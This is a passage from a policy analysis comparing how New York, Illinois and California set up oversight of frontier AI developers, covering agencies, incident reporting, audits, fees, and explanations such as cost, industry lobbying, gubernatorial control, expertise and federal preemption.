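The department also divides the cost of running the system among the large developers. The registration rule resembles a licence, because a large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without a current filing and payment. But the text gives DIGIT no grounds for refusing a complete filing because a model is dangerous. The daily fine is also small and would total $365,000 over a year, or about 0.07 percent of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large".

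DIGIT cannot approve a safety framework or block a release. Only the Attorney General can sue for the larger penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act also copies California's definition of a critical safety incident, which leaves out thefts of model weights that have not yet led to anyone being hurt. DIGIT might be able to cover those thefts by regulation, since it may seek additional information that would help safety and transparency.

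#### Start-up

Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire on 21 September 2026, just over three months before the law takes effect. According to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, the hire was Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had led compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. As deputy director, Gilman oversees the law's rollout. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that existing department staff with cybersecurity and AI experience were already working on the rollout, and that more full-time staff were due to join.

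According to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a secondhand account in Ukrainian, the state budget includes $10.4 million for computer systems and staff, but officials had not given a final headcount. The state's own budget papers would be a better source for the figure.

DIGIT has since opened its registration portal. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the department has issued guidance setting quarterly deadlines for the risk summaries, and that the Attorney General announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November. A new center at Binghamton University will evaluate AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The center has $55 million in donations and capital, more than five times DIGIT's reported budget.

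DIGIT's enforcement powers have not yet taken effect, so none of this shows whether it can regulate well. But legislators now have an office to which they can add powers. LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) records that in May the act's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, introduced a bill that would have the office set minimum standards for safety frameworks. The bill went to committee.

The choice of host agency may also help states share AI reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposed that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already have. An emergency agency such as OES would not ordinarily belong to that network.

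### Illinois and its existing agencies

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. An earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), followed SB 53 closely. It directed incident reports to the state's emergency management agency, gave the technology department the task of reviewing definitions, and proposed a public computing cluster called ILCompute.

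Illinois's enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also relies on existing bodies, but divides the information differently. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. They must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report and send one to both offices within 30 days of receiving it.

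This avoids much of the problem with SB 53, under which one office may hold evidence that another needs. The Illinois Attorney General can compare an incident report with an auditor's findings about the same company. But summaries of internal-use risks go only to the emergency agency, and developers may redact trade secrets and security information from the audit reports they send.

Large developers pay for the system, as in New York. The engrossed text, an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, divides the agency's estimated costs among them and adds any deficit from previous years. It also protects employees who report dangers to the agency or the Attorney General, whereas SB 53 does not list OES among the recipients of protected reports.

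| | California SB 53 | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | OES | DIGIT | Emergency agency and Attorney General |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory audits | No | No | Annual from 2028 |
| Developers pay for administration | No | Yes | Yes |
| First annual state report due | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

Five explanations for California's choices can be checked against these cases. The states differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate one cause, but it can show where an explanation fails.

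### Cost and the suspense file

The privacy agency, the only new California regulator in the group, is some evidence for this explanation. The measure that created it bypassed the Appropriations committees and included its own funding. A bill to create a similar agency would have faced the suspense file in both committees. SB 313 of 2023, an earlier bill that proposed an AI office, never left the Senate committee's suspense file.

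But cost did not automatically stop an AI program in California. The Senate Appropriations Committee let the Division through in May 2024, and the Assembly Appropriations Committee let SB 813's commission through in August 2026. Legislators also approved AB 1405's auditor registry despite GovOps's high cost estimate.

New York and Illinois also show how to shift the cost from taxpayers to developers. If six developers split New York's reported $10.4 million equally, each would pay about $1.7 million, or 0.35 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million. The August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 removed similar fees, so it is doubtful that their main aim was to save public money.

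Fees would not have covered the cost of starting the Division. The estimates that the California Department of Technology, the Government Operations Agency and the Department of Finance prepared in the summer of 2024 would show how large that cost was expected to be. A record of what the Appropriations chair's staff asked Wiener to change would show whether the committee was concerned about the cost or about the office itself.

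### Industry opposition

In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), a study of federal agencies, the political scientist Terry Moe argued that groups unable to defeat a program often use their influence to weaken the agency that runs it. The final SB 1047 fits his account fairly well, because opponents failed to stop the bill in the Legislature but the Division, its specialist staff office, was removed. The timing also makes this explanation plausible. On 23 July 2024, Anthropic asked the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee to delete the Division, and the committee did so 23 days later.

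The other states make opposition less convincing as a general explanation. New York's amendments addressed some complaints about broad duties but also added an office. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported a bill with compulsory audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis of SB 813. Legislators had amended the Illinois bill to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the emergency agency itself, including concerns about auditors' qualifications and confidential information, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

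Companies may have changed their minds after 2024 as the technology advanced and other states acted. They may also care more about what a law requires than about which office handles the filings. The Chamber of Commerce, for example, kept opposing SB 53 even though the bill created no regulator.

Wiener's correspondence with Anthropic and other companies between June and August 2024 could settle the matter for SB 1047, especially if it included draft amendments. The public may never see it, because California's Legislative Open Records Act exempts legislators' correspondence. Lobbying disclosures generally list the bills a company worked on but not the changes it requested.

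### The governor's control of appointments and staff

A governor might accept an AI regulator but resist one that others can control. New York's example supports this idea, since DIGIT has no board and its staff answer to a superintendent whom the governor nominates. Governor Hochul negotiated the amendments that created DIGIT and announced its first hire. Utah's office is also part of an executive department.

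SB 53's final changes fit the same pattern, since they moved work from the elected Attorney General to OES and CDT, which are both under the governor. The transfer to GovOps of the work planned for SB 813's commission also fits.

However, SB 1047's original Division would also have been under the governor's control, like DIGIT, and it was still dropped from the bill. The governor would have appointed most members of the Board that remained. The August 2024 amendments also sent companies' filings to the Attorney General, which is hard to explain if the goal was to give Newsom control.

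David Lewis found in *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003) that Congress was more likely to protect new federal agencies from presidential control when the other party held the White House. Democrats controlled the governorship and the Legislature in California, so his finding could explain why the Board's members had so little protection from dismissal. It cannot explain why New York, which Democrats also controlled, created an office and California did not.

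*Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), by John Huber and Charles Shipan, compared state laws on health programs for people on low incomes. It found that legislatures tend to write more detailed instructions when they disagree with the executive and have the capacity to do so. California's legislature kept control of SB 53's definitions, while New York's gave DIGIT power to add reporting duties. Both states have professional legislatures, so capacity alone does not explain the difference.

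The most useful evidence would be the advice Newsom received before signing or vetoing each bill. California agencies usually write an enrolled bill report for the governor, setting out a bill's costs and problems. State law requires a departing governor's records to go to the State Archives and allows no restriction on access to enrolled bill files. The files on SB 1047 and SB 53 should become available after Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Researchers would still need messages between his staff and Wiener's to learn who proposed the amendments.

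### Lack of technical expertise

California had few officials who could judge a frontier developer's tests, and Anthropic cited this in arguing against the Division. New York's experience suggests the shortage is real. DIGIT had no full-time staff nine months after Hochul signed the original bill, and its first hire was a compliance lawyer. New York also turned to a university center for technical evaluation.

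But New York created its office first and treated the shortage as a problem to solve later. Utah appointed a mathematician to lead its team, and California's privacy agency chose a technologist, Ashkan Soltani, as its first executive director. Giving the work to an existing body does not supply the missing skills, as CDT showed when it requested extra staff for SB 53.

Illinois relies on private auditors for much of the expertise. Rewind 93.5 reported that the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, was comfortable requiring audits because both small specialist firms and large accounting firms were available. His view conflicts with California's decision in 2025 to drop audits that would not have begun until 2030. The supply of auditors may have improved since then, but whether Illinois has enough will not be clear until the first audits in 2028.

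A regulator needs experience in regulation as well as technical skill. New York's financial department already writes rules for private companies, examines them and charges them for supervision. CDT, California's first choice of host, had no such experience, which made it a weaker fit even if neither state had enough AI specialists. California's legislators could, however, have chosen another department.

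Staffing plans, job descriptions and consulting contracts from OES, CDT and DIGIT would show which skills each office has. But to test whether expertise determined the 2024 design, researchers would need to find out whether CDT or GovOps told legislators that it could not recruit the Division's staff.

### The threat of federal preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. President Trump's December 2025 order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with that policy. Spangler reported that a White House official repeated in September 2026 that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy.

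The order alone does not cancel a state statute. The task force has to persuade a court that a federal law or the Constitution overrides the statute. Congress could override state rules directly, but a similar attempt failed in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

This threat cannot explain why the Division was removed in August 2024, because Trump had not yet returned to office. It could have influenced SB 53, since a state that expects federal law to preempt its own has a reason not to hire a large staff. But Wiener expanded SB 53 within days of the Senate vote, before Trump's order, and no public document connects the later cuts to preemption.

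New York is the clearest counterexample to this explanation. According to National Law Review, Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after Trump's order and then approved amendments creating a new office. In Illinois, Pritzker presented state action as a response to the lack of federal law. He said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

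The threat may have encouraged states to copy one another so that companies would have less reason to complain about conflicting rules. All three frontier laws let the state accept a sufficiently strict federal reporting system in place of its own. New York would still receive copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept a federal system only if it included comparable independent audits. These clauses would not protect the state laws from an express ban by Congress.

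The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would have a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license IVOs. According to the Assembly privacy committee's summary, the center would set IVOs' qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, refer possible violations to the US Attorney General and, unlike GovOps under SB 813, review audit results.

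If Congress passed the draft, a firm might need a federal licence for compulsory frontier audits and a separate California designation for voluntary ones. GovOps could reduce the duplication by recognizing the federal qualifications. If the final act also overrode state rules on frontier developers, DIGIT could lose much of its work soon after hiring its staff, while California would have few specialist positions to reassign.

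Drafts and correspondence from the SB 53 and RAISE negotiations would show whether legislators changed either law because of this risk. Letters to state officials from the White House or the task force would be especially useful, as would any advice from state lawyers on whether a new office was more vulnerable to a federal challenge than an existing one.
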